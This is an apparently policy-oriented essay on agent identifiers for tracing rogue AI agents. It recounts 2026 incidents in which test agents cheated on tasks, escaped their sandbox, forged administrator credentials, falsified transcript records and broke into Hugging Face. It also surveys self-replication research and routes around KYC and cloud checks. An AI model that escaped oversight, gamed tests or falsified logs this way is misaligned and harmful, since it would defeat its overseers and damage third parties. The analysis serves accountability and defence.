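### Why not ban them?

Ball expects policymakers to want a ban, but thinks it would mostly be a mistake. A self-sustaining agent must earn money to keep running, and if it cannot do so lawfully, it can still turn to theft, hacking or blackmail. He compares a ban to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the problems of the drug trade. Hadfield and colleagues similarly worry that too many restrictions on payments might drive agents to less regulated financial systems.

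Instead, he wants each agent to have a persistent, unique identifier, like the Social Security number an American keeps for life. The identifier should link the agent to its human user when it has one, so people would need unique identifiers too. An agent without a user would have its own identifier, which businesses could use to blacklist it and freeze its assets if it committed crimes, though it could go on trading if it obeyed the law.

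Ball would limit even lawful agents of this kind. He thinks they should not be able to buy up the houses on his street and bulldoze them, for example, and he wants a good deal of friction whenever they try to affect the physical world. He also wants to protect anonymous speech for humans. A person could keep an anonymous social-media account, but could not anonymously rent large-scale computing from Amazon Web Services or order synthetic DNA.

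The argument that a ban would push agents into crime doesn't show that access would keep them out of it. By Ball's own account, the number of self-sustaining agents depends on how profitable it is for them to operate independently. Lawful work would make it more profitable. Identification might therefore reduce the share of agents that are criminal while greatly increasing the total number of agents, so the number of criminal agents could rise or fall.

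Good behaviour is also weak evidence of a patient agent's intentions. An agent that intended serious harm might trade lawfully for years while it accumulated money and computing power, and its record would be clean until it acted. The incentive works best on agents that want to exist and prosper within the rules for a long time, and it does nothing about an agent that expects to be able to ignore the rules later.

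A blacklist also has to impose a real loss on the agents it lists. An agent loses very little if it can abandon a bad identifier and start a fresh copy under a new one. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein address this problem by distinguishing "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a stable AI actor with coherent goals that a penalty can affect.

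Their solution is a company run by AIs, which they call an "A-corp". It would own money and computing power, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to guard the certificate and share it only with agents that have the same goals, because a disloyal subordinate could seize the company's assets. The AIs in charge would lose those assets if the company broke the law. This makes Ball's proposal to freeze assets more important than the blacklist, because an agent can copy itself in seconds but cannot copy its money.

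### Punishing a whole model family

Ball considers tying identifiers to a model or a model family instead of an individual agent. His example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model proved especially malicious, a crime by one self-sustaining copy could get all the others blacklisted worldwide. He presents this as a thought exercise and says the real threshold would probably have to be much higher than one.

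The aim is to influence how AI systems build their successors. Ball expects AI agents to conduct most or all of the research at AI companies within a few years. If all self-sustaining copies of a badly behaved model lost access to the lawful economy, these agents would have a reason to align later versions of themselves well.

This only works if the agents doing the research care whether later versions can survive on their own. Nothing in the essay shows that they would. The company's human managers would have little reason to care, because the penalty applies only to self-sustaining copies, and paying customers could keep using their copies as before. A penalty that also covered those customers would give the company a much stronger motive, but it would do great harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

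A better reason for family-wide penalties is that copies of a model have the same weights, so one copy's crime is some evidence about the others. Aviation regulators ground a whole type of aircraft when a crash points to a design fault, but not when the pilot was drunk. Similarly, a family-wide penalty makes sense if the crime came from the model's training, and much less sense if it came from an instruction someone gave to one copy.

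A fixed number of crimes would also be a poor threshold for blacklisting a model family. If a million copies of a model were running on their own and one in 100,000 committed a crime, a threshold of ten would blacklist a family that was almost entirely lawful, so the rule would have to use a rate. Even then, if the model were open-weight, a rival company could run many copies and order them to commit crimes to get the whole family blacklisted. And once enough other copies had committed crimes to trigger the blacklisting, a copy would gain nothing by behaving well. Ball's alternative, an identifier for each instance, avoids these problems but makes it easier for an agent to start again under a new identifier.

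### Who may hold an identifier, and who must check it

In the workshop's design, an agent can get a PPID only by tethering itself to a principal. A service that required PPIDs would therefore refuse every ownerless agent, including lawful ones. This would amount to a ban on ownerless agents wherever services required PPIDs, and Ball thinks such a ban would push agents into crime.

Governments that have considered the question agree with the workshop. Jasmin Lau, a Singaporean minister, told Parliament in November 2026 that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us" (Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*). Estonia's plan would let an agent act for someone in government portals, but the person would remain responsible and the agent would get no personal identification code (ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*).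 Mõtsküla argues that an agent needs a collar, which shows whose it is, rather than a passport, which would give it a standing of its own. Arbel and colleagues would let AIs run a company but require identifiable humans to own it.

It would be technically possible to give identifiers to ownerless agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes identities that are independent of any human operator and reputations that agents build through records on a blockchain. A business could use such an identifier to recognise an agent that had robbed someone last month, if the agent had kept the same identifier. That may be enough for Ball's purposes, even though the identifier could not lead anyone to a person who might pay compensation or go to prison.

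The two proposals also differ on whether checking identification is required. Hadfield and colleagues make it optional. They would allow an ID to be required for riskier activities, but they want to start without legislation, so it is unclear who would impose the requirement on an unwilling business. Ball thinks the link to a human user should be mandatory in many cases. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. Under their rules, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate, so anyone who wanted an enforceable contract would have to look for the certificate.

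A gentler approach is to reward registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for tiers of registration modelled on corporate law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. The next tier records the agent's function, the deployer responsible, what data it may access and how autonomous it is, and offers legal protections to encourage deployers to register. These protections should appeal to businesses, but would give little incentive to a terrorist or to an agent that had copied itself abroad.

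Optional checking suits online shopping, but it is a serious weakness against rogue agents, because an agent that does not want to show an identifier can look for a business that does not ask for one. Ball's position is stronger here, at least for cloud computing and large payments.

He also wants everyone involved in a transaction to be able to see whose agent it is, whereas the workshop would hide the principal behind a code. If every business sees a different code, one bank cannot warn another about a criminal agent by sharing its code. The registry would have to keep a blacklist and apply it to all of the agent's codes, which is workable but gives the registry much more power than a neutral record-keeper has.

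### What a licence plate does

Politicians and officials explain these ideas by comparing them to familiar documents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, said that nobody may drive in America without a licence plate, insurance and some way to find out who is responsible. He said his bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*). The bill would do less than that. A federal agency would write standards for finding and controlling agents on an organisation's own networks, and only federal agencies and their contractors would have to adopt them (Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026)).

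Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a common identity system for agents, which PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) likens to a digital birth certificate. In Singapore, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry for agents similar to Singpass, the country's digital identity system for people. The government is studying whether it needs such a registry and whether the domain name system could do part of the job (The Straits Times' *S'pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*).

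A birth certificate records where someone came from, a driver's licence shows that its holder passed a test, and a licence plate can be traced to a car's owner. Hadfield and colleagues compare their PPID to the plate. This is the best match of the three because both let the police, but not the public, learn the owner's name.

A licence plate does not stop a car from hitting anyone, prove who was driving, or show that the brakes work. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a label indicating an AI agent's involvement proves only that an agent was involved, unless registration also ties the agent to a legal person.

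The comparison is most misleading about cars without plates. A police officer can see that a plate is missing and pull the car over, but an agent without an identifier can look like a human user. The police can also impound a car, whereas an agent may have copies running elsewhere. And a car nearly always has an owner with a home address, which the kind of agent that worries Ball would lack.

### What both proposals take for granted

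Hadfield and her co-authors and Ball disagree about a good deal, but their proposals work against rogue agents only if several things are true:

1. A rogue agent shows its identifier while it is doing harm, or the people it deals with can tell that it is an agent without one. An agent that steals a human's password does neither.
2. It cannot get enough money and computing from suppliers who do not ask for an identifier.
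3. The registry's information is correct, and the person it names is the one responsible. If the agent has no owner, its identifier must at least stay with it and its copies.
4. Somebody acts on the information in time for it to matter. A bank can hold a transfer for a day, but some harms take less than a day and some nobody can undo.
5. Agents, or the people behind them, fear losing access enough to change what they do.
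6. Enough businesses join the system before a dangerous agent appears. Ball thinks that "we are nowhere near" building the infrastructure. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, because of its incompetence and the public's distrust of federal identification, and he suggests that a start-up or non-profit that does not yet exist may have to do it.

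## Whether identifiers would have sped up the tracing of agents that escaped in 2026

AI companies lost control of agents several times in 2026 while testing them. These incidents provide some evidence on how victims find out whose agents attacked them and whether identifiers would have helped. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

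OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they all got their software packages from one internal server. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

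*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through that server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to its records but did not pay them.

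### From the break-in to a name

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. These are its main dates:

- 20 April to 26 May: Agents in training runs began leaving files on the package server, and from 12 May they used such files as notes to one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet and were using leaked credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time.
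- 26 and 27 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders connected the activity with the test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- 4 to 7 July: The server went down under the agents' traffic. Responders found that agents had taken it over, so they rebuilt it and withdrew the credential that many research jobs had shared. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
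- 8 to 10 July: Agents in new runs reached the internet through another weakness in the server. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and they found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production machines and copied private code.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
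- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had touched any of OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: An alert about OpenAI's own research systems led its staff to start shutting ExploitGym down.
- 20 July: The two companies discovered that they were probably investigating the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

It therefore took nine days after the first command on Hugging Face's machines to find out whose agents had sent it. Hugging Face did not need to know this to remove them. It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues. The attack was already fading, because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Something outside the agents' control had probably shut them down.

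Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a victim can know a lot about an attack without knowing the attacker. With the help of AI tools, its staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of days. They could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. They suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, as the main model involved was an unreleased one that its developer was testing.

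### What the match depended on

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's research systems, not Hugging Face. Agents were attacking those systems, and a monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal accounts linked to the package server. While investigating, responders found a storage account on an outside platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had been keeping files in the account, which belonged to a user of the platform whose credentials had leaked. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced.

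Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI gave a similar account at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI understood what had happened only when Hugging Face said that the credentials no longer worked.

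The server name was the clue most like an agent identifier, because it led only to OpenAI. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, the companies could have identified the source that day by sharing their evidence. Hugging Face's public post mentioned neither the server name nor the storage account, so OpenAI could not have recognised its own system from the post.

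A victim could send such clues in confidence to the main AI developers and ask each to search its records. That might have saved three or four days in July, and it requires no identifiers. It would fail if the agents did not come from one of those developers, or if the developer's records were poor.

OpenAI's records were good enough to show that its agents were responsible, but nobody there had checked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, concluded that the company apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outsider until Hugging Face went public. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her that reading agents' logs should be elementary for a leading laboratory. The disclosure alone was not enough, since OpenAI responded at first by asking about its own data. Without the unrelated alert two days later, the match might have taken much longer.

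### Two labels with different readers

"Identifier" could mean a public agent identifier or an internal credential. The public identifier, which Chan, Hadfield and Ball propose, is for outsiders such as Hugging Face. An internal credential is a key or token that a laboratory gives an agent for use on the laboratory's own systems. If every agent has its own credential, the laboratory's staff can tell which agent did what, but outsiders learn nothing from it.

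OpenAI had neither. Many research jobs shared a credential for the package server, so the credential could not show which job had written a message or changed a setting. The table gives a judgement of how much each kind of label would have helped at each stage.

| Date | A separate internal credential for each agent | A public agent identifier |
|---|---|---|
| May | Probably: staff could have seen which supposedly isolated jobs were writing to each other | Possibly, on the traffic that left through OpenAI's approved gateway |
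| 26–27 June | Little: responders already knew which test was responsible | No: the target was OpenAI's own server |
| 4–7 July | Yes: staff could have picked out the jobs that took over the server | No |
| 8–10 July | Yes, if the agents could not forge or avoid it | Only if outside services had insisted on one |
| 11–13 July | It would have helped OpenAI stop the right jobs once someone raised the alarm | Yes, if the agents had shown it |
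| 16–17 July | Little: Hugging Face could not have read it | Yes, if Hugging Face had recorded one |
| 19–20 July | Yes: it would have sped up the search inside OpenAI | Yes: Hugging Face could have confirmed the match at once |

A public identifier would have been most useful from 11 to 17 July. Hugging Face could have called OpenAI by 13 July instead of on 20 July. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but it might have prevented some of what happened on 19 July. That day, agents running on another unreleased model found a stolen key and forging tools that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to become administrators again. Agents also read 956 stored secrets, including keys to OpenAI's security tools. If OpenAI had shut down the test and cleaned the server a week earlier, the stolen key and forging tools would have been gone.

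### Why the agents would probably have shown no identifier

All this depends on Hugging Face receiving an identifier, which seems unlikely. OpenAI believed that agents in the July tests could not reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them identifiers for outsiders to see. The agents got out through a flaw in the package server, which was not designed to attach identifiers. An agent could have identified itself, but nothing would have made it do so.

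The agents attacked Hugging Face through accounts and machines that belonged to other people. They logged in with leaked user credentials, ran much of the attack from the Modal customer's application, and later used credentials stolen from Hugging Face. A security team that traced the traffic would first have reached the Modal customer, and one that traced the accounts would have reached Hugging Face users. The customer and the users had only left something exposed.

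Better identity checks at Modal or Hugging Face would have verified these innocent people more thoroughly. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the attack would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company (*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). A borrowed identifier that pointed to the wrong country could be worse than no identifier.

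One episode suggests what might happen if agents had to declare where they came from. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face turned some of the agents away as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server, so the origin of the traffic worked as a crude public label. Agents then started looking for ways around the block, and the break-in began the next day. The record doesn't show that the refusals led Hugging Face to contact OpenAI, and a website that blocks a few bots would have little reason to do so.

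The activity in May is a better case for public identifiers. Those agents reached the internet through a gateway that OpenAI had approved for research jobs that needed web access, so OpenAI could have attached an identifier there without the agents' cooperation. Hugging Face might then have noticed that an OpenAI agent was using its customers' accounts, more than six weeks before the July attack. But OpenAI says the May activity came from an unrelated research job, and it has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack. A warning might have made both companies more careful, though OpenAI's own staff had already noticed something wrong in May and the problem continued.

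To refuse agents without identifiers, Hugging Face would have had to require an identifier from every program that uploaded data, including ordinary scripts. Loopholes would remain unless the rule also covered old accounts. Hugging Face could not have blocked everything that looked automated, because it encourages people to bring agents to its site, and Forlini describes a button for adding one.

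Tying each credential to the program or device it was issued to might have done more good than identifying agents, and it requires no registry or public identifier. A leaked credential works for whoever copies it, which is also the weakness behind instance spoofing. If Hugging Face had tied its credentials in this way, the 14 that the agents found on 10 July would have been much less useful, although agents this persistent might have found another way in.

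Most registration proposals would not have covered these agents. Warner's bill covers agents that represent users, but these agents represented nobody outside OpenAI. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, and few OpenAI employees had access to it. A law meant to catch escaped agents would have to apply to models in testing, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

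Even with perfect labeling, Hugging Face would have received about 700 labels. Linking parent agents to their sub-agents, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would have helped only a little, because these agents came from separate runs and recruited one another over the message board. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, but it had not launched the agents that took on that work. The links would have shown that all the agents came from OpenAI, which was what mattered to Hugging Face, but not which agents were directing others.

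### Would separate internal credentials have done better?

Separate credentials would have been useful much earlier. In May, agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a credential and were reading each other's files. If each agent had had its own, a simple check could have flagged every file that one agent wrote and another read. Staff would still have had to decide that this mattered, since sharing some files through a package server is normal.

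The events of 27 June show that identifying agents can achieve nothing if nobody acts on the information. Responders knew that the suspicious traffic came from ExploitGym and that agents were using the package server as a message board, but they let the test run for another week. When the server failed, the people leading the response did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. Better labels would not have changed the advice to continue the test; someone needed the authority and willingness to stop it on an early warning.

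OpenAI's repairs in early July may even have made individual agents harder to trace. OpenAI sensibly removed the shared credential from new research jobs, because agents had used it to become administrators. But parts of the rebuilt server could still be used without a credential, and on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Some of the traffic then had no label, whereas before it had one shared by too many jobs.

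SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends nearly the reverse: credentials that expire quickly, accounts with only the access they need, and monitoring of the accounts that software uses. It argues that exposed credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they could run commands, and that the remedy is the same with or without AI. This seems right for the July attack, where an ordinary leak gave the agents their first accounts at Hugging Face.

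Agents can also forge internal credentials. They forged administrator credentials in June, and again on 13 July after stealing the server's signing key. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A separate credential for each agent is therefore much less useful if agents can take over the system that issues it, so that system would have to run somewhere they cannot reach and keep its own logs. OpenAI similarly thinks that security controls in general should overlap and not depend on one another.

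The best evidence for internal identification is the alert of 19 July, which came from monitoring of internal accounts. Staff connected it with ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. That was too slow to keep agents from reading the 956 secrets, but far quicker than the nine days it took to connect the agents to Hugging Face. Unlike Hugging Face's staff, the responders could inspect the machines and find out which jobs were running.

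OpenAI puts more weight on reading the agents' reasoning. It claims that its current monitoring system, which scans the reasoning models write out before acting, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An identifier read by outsiders could not have given a warning that early, because the agents had not yet reached the target. But the company tested its system on an incident it had already studied in detail, and the alerts in June and July show that a warning does not guarantee a response.

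OpenAI also plans tools to find and halt tests by type of job, agent or task, and better procedures for notifying outsiders. None of the planned measures would let an outsider recognise an OpenAI agent, which is a gap because a victim may notice an attack that the developer has missed, as Hugging Face did.

### Reconstructing who did what

Separate credentials would have made the later investigation cheaper. Wijk and colleagues had roughly 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. To check their coverage, they searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The work took six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 of computing, and they relied heavily on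 AI assistants that made mistakes. A server log that recorded each agent's credential would have shown almost immediately which agent wrote each message.

Such a log has to be kept where the agents can't alter it. At least 96 of the transcripts contain false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this method by agents, but say they could have missed subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two accounts may refer to different records, but they leave some doubt about how far investigators can trust an agent's transcript.

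The agents also had trouble identifying one another. They chose their own names on the message board, and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unintended action. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each signing agent published a key alongside its name, which others could use to check its later messages. Wijk and colleagues counted 19 agents with such keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

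This scheme is a small, working version of a verifiable identifier. A signature showed that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who had launched that agent, and nothing stopped an agent from falsely claiming a name in the first place. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The scheme helped the agents coordinate but would not have helped Hugging Face. An identifier that leads to a responsible company needs an issuer outside the group of agents that use it.

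By late 2026, organizations outside the laboratories were working on a common standard. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to agents, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, published in November. The security group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had expanded its work on agents from eight items to 25 in a year. Some of this work covers records that agents cannot tamper with and ways to suspend agents, which would both have been useful in July. But standards bodies cannot require laboratories to adopt their standards, and governments had not yet decided who would.

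### The other escapes

The July attack was one of several. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed four accounts on four services, intruding on outsiders they used along the way. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. Biometric Update reported that a later government review found the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

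Anthropic had a similar problem when a configuration error gave agents in its tests internet access and they reached other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, and that the tests went back to April.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Delay before the victim knew whose agent it was | What closed the gap |
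|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Hugging Face credentials | 13–26 May | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access | Unclear; public in August | OpenAI's later investigation |
| OpenAI's package server | From 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June | About a day, but nine days to see the full extent | An alert, then an outage |
| Modal customer's application | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, which contacted Modal on 13 July | At least 11 days | The match on 20 July |
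| Organization 1 user's account | 9–13 July | OpenAI, after the alert of 19 July | At least 11 days | OpenAI's search of the agents' files |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Nine days | The match on 20 July |
| OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | Hours | An alert about internal accounts |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear; Anthropic reported it | Up to about three months | Anthropic's disclosure |
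| Australian Medicare portal | Before September | Unclear | Unclear; public in September | Official confirmation |

The three-month figure for Anthropic assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the victims learned no earlier than the public did. Even so, the pattern is fairly clear. OpenAI traced attacks on its own systems to its own tests within hours or about a day, while outsiders waited more than a week to be told, and some could not be told at all. A public identifier is meant to close this gap between what a laboratory can look up and what a victim can see.

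Identifiers would probably have sped up tracing more often in the quieter cases. Hugging Face noticed the attack because its monitoring software detected signs of a large intrusion. An agent that opens only a few files may not trigger an alarm, so the files' owner may never look for a culprit. If the agent had gone through a gateway that attached an identifier, the owner's access log would at least contain a name that a later search could find. The agent's developer could also search its own logs and tell the owner, if it had kept them and was willing to admit what they contained.

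Without identifiers, tracing an agent can depend on its developer's willingness to come forward. OpenAI went public the day after the match and shared its findings with Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so OpenAI had reason to expect that others might find out. A company that discovered an unnoticed intrusion would have less reason to disclose it. An identifier in the victim's log would make the victim less dependent on the company's honesty, which is perhaps the best argument for public identifiers that these incidents provide.

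These cases were also relatively easy to trace. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the software they expected to grade them. Much of what Hugging Face knows comes from logs it recovered from the Modal customer's machine, and a more careful attacker might have wiped them.

Above all, the developers still held the models, so there was always a company that could answer questions, search its records and turn the agents off. OpenAI had reported all work involving the responsible model family shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running on 29 July. If OpenAI needed that long to find every copy on its own computers, a developer would find it much harder to trace agents that had taken their weights elsewhere, and no incident from 2026 shows whether identifiers would help with those.

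## Whether self-replicating agents could do without a valid identifier

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on machines that OpenAI paid for and could turn off. A self-sustaining agent would need a copy of its own weights and its own money, computing power and accounts with the services it uses. It would also have to make new copies faster than people shut down the old ones. It has to get some of these resources from providers that already ask customers who they are. Requiring an identifier could strengthen those checks, but it would not help at steps where no provider controls access.

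Qu and colleagues, who include the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, describe four levels on the way to such an agent. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power. At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs. At level 3, it can set up copies of itself elsewhere, so shutting down one copy no longer stops it. At level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code when services change their rules. Qu and colleagues place the choke point at level 2, where an agent may have money but still depend on one host, or on one account that required proof of identity, so whoever can close that account can stop the agent.

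### What agents can already do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures progress towards self-replication with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks cover obtaining model weights and computing power, copying a model onto the computers obtained, and keeping access to them. Some require the model to pass the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial services use, or to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

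In tests, the models of 2025 were best at obtaining money and computing, and weaker at copying themselves and keeping their access. This is a problem for anyone relying on gatekeepers, because providers of money and computing are the ones who ask who the customer is. But the test tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without prompting.

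Tests from 2026 suggest that copying has become much easier. Palisade Research, a security laboratory, instructed agents to break into other computers, install the necessary software and start a copy of a model there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Models such as Claude and GPT cannot read their own weights, so the researchers had them install the open-weight model Qwen.

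Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from these results. Assuming an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours, or a doubling about every 53 minutes if the spread began with one copy. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Its test machines had weak defences, and it told the agents which machines to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared some of the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time the agent took over another machine would be conspicuous.

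Smaller models would be less conspicuous. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They ran a nine-billion-parameter model on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*).

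Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double its number of copies. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

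### Getting the weights

To replicate itself, an agent running on a closed model would have to copy the model's weights off the developer's computers. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that the July agents did not do this. Only the developer's own security can prevent the copying, and a public identifier adds nothing to that security because the agent has not yet dealt with anyone outside the developer.

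An agent might also get more computing power by starting unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that hosts it, without taking its weights elsewhere. METR judged in May 2026 that such small rogue deployments had become plausible. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who discussed the report, attributes the motive to training, which rewards models for solving problems very aggressively or for convincing their trainers that they have solved them.

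An agent running on an open-weight model would not need to steal the weights, because anyone can download them, often from sites that do not ask who the visitor is. Zhou and Freeman note that a self-copying program could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site on each new machine. The hosting sites could start asking for identifiers, but this would affect only new downloads, and many people already have copies they can pass on.

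### Money, with and without a bank

Qu and colleagues define a self-funding agent as one whose expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, using tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and retrying whatever fails. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, and a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An agent that earned $200 a week and ran this model continuously would spend about $168 of it on the model, leaving very little to pay for a copy.

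Other evidence that agents cannot yet support themselves is becoming outdated. In late 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the work on the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects, but agents have improved considerably since. Ball expects competition among agents to push the price of routine online work down to subsistence level, and therefore expects many of them to turn to crime, which can pay better.

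An agent that earns ordinary money needs somewhere to keep it. Banks are likely to be the strictest check it faces, because the law in most countries requires them to establish who their customers are. Chan and colleagues point out that a service that authenticates its users can already attribute an agent's actions to the user whose account it has, without any agent identifier. But the bank's check identifies the account holder, who may not be the one controlling the account. An agent might pay a person to open an account, and that person would pass the check with their real identity. Qu and colleagues mention a website, RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

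Banks' checks on customers have a poor record against human criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its money-laundering controls, after three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. Nobody counts the people whom the checks deterred or turned away, so these cases leave them out. The cases still suggest that a patient customer with a plausible front can keep an account for years.

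An agent could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls it without having to prove an identity, and nobody can disable the wallet at the protocol level. Hadfield and colleagues consider cryptocurrency a particularly dangerous route for a rogue agent because it also lacks oversight and its payments can't be reversed.

An agent could earn and spend cryptocurrency without ever using an exchange. It would then avoid the identity checks that people usually count on, which exchanges in the United States and the European Union must make when they convert cryptocurrency into dollars or euros. An agent has no rent or groceries to pay for, and it may be able to buy what it needs to run with cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues list services, including OpenRouter, that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and say that some cloud services are starting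 to accept it too. Only the companies that accept the agent's payments would then be in a position to ask for identification, which they could do out of caution or because a law required it.

Hadfield and colleagues think extending KYC checks across the economy would be "onerous" and hard to do uniformly. They suggest starting with the models, which developers could train to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This would cost little and probably keep many ordinary agents away from cryptocurrency, but it would not restrain an agent that someone had deliberately released. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models.

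### Computing, bought or taken

Ball calls the cost of computing the one intrinsic limit on replication. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but every copy of a large language model needs expensive hardware for as long as it runs. Cloud providers rent out most of this hardware, so they are the most promising place for an identity check.

Cloud providers do not yet have to check much about who their customers are. A new customer typically needs a payment card, so the provider in effect relies on the bank's identity check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department had not issued a final rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. Even if adopted, it would not have set up equivalent checks on Americans.

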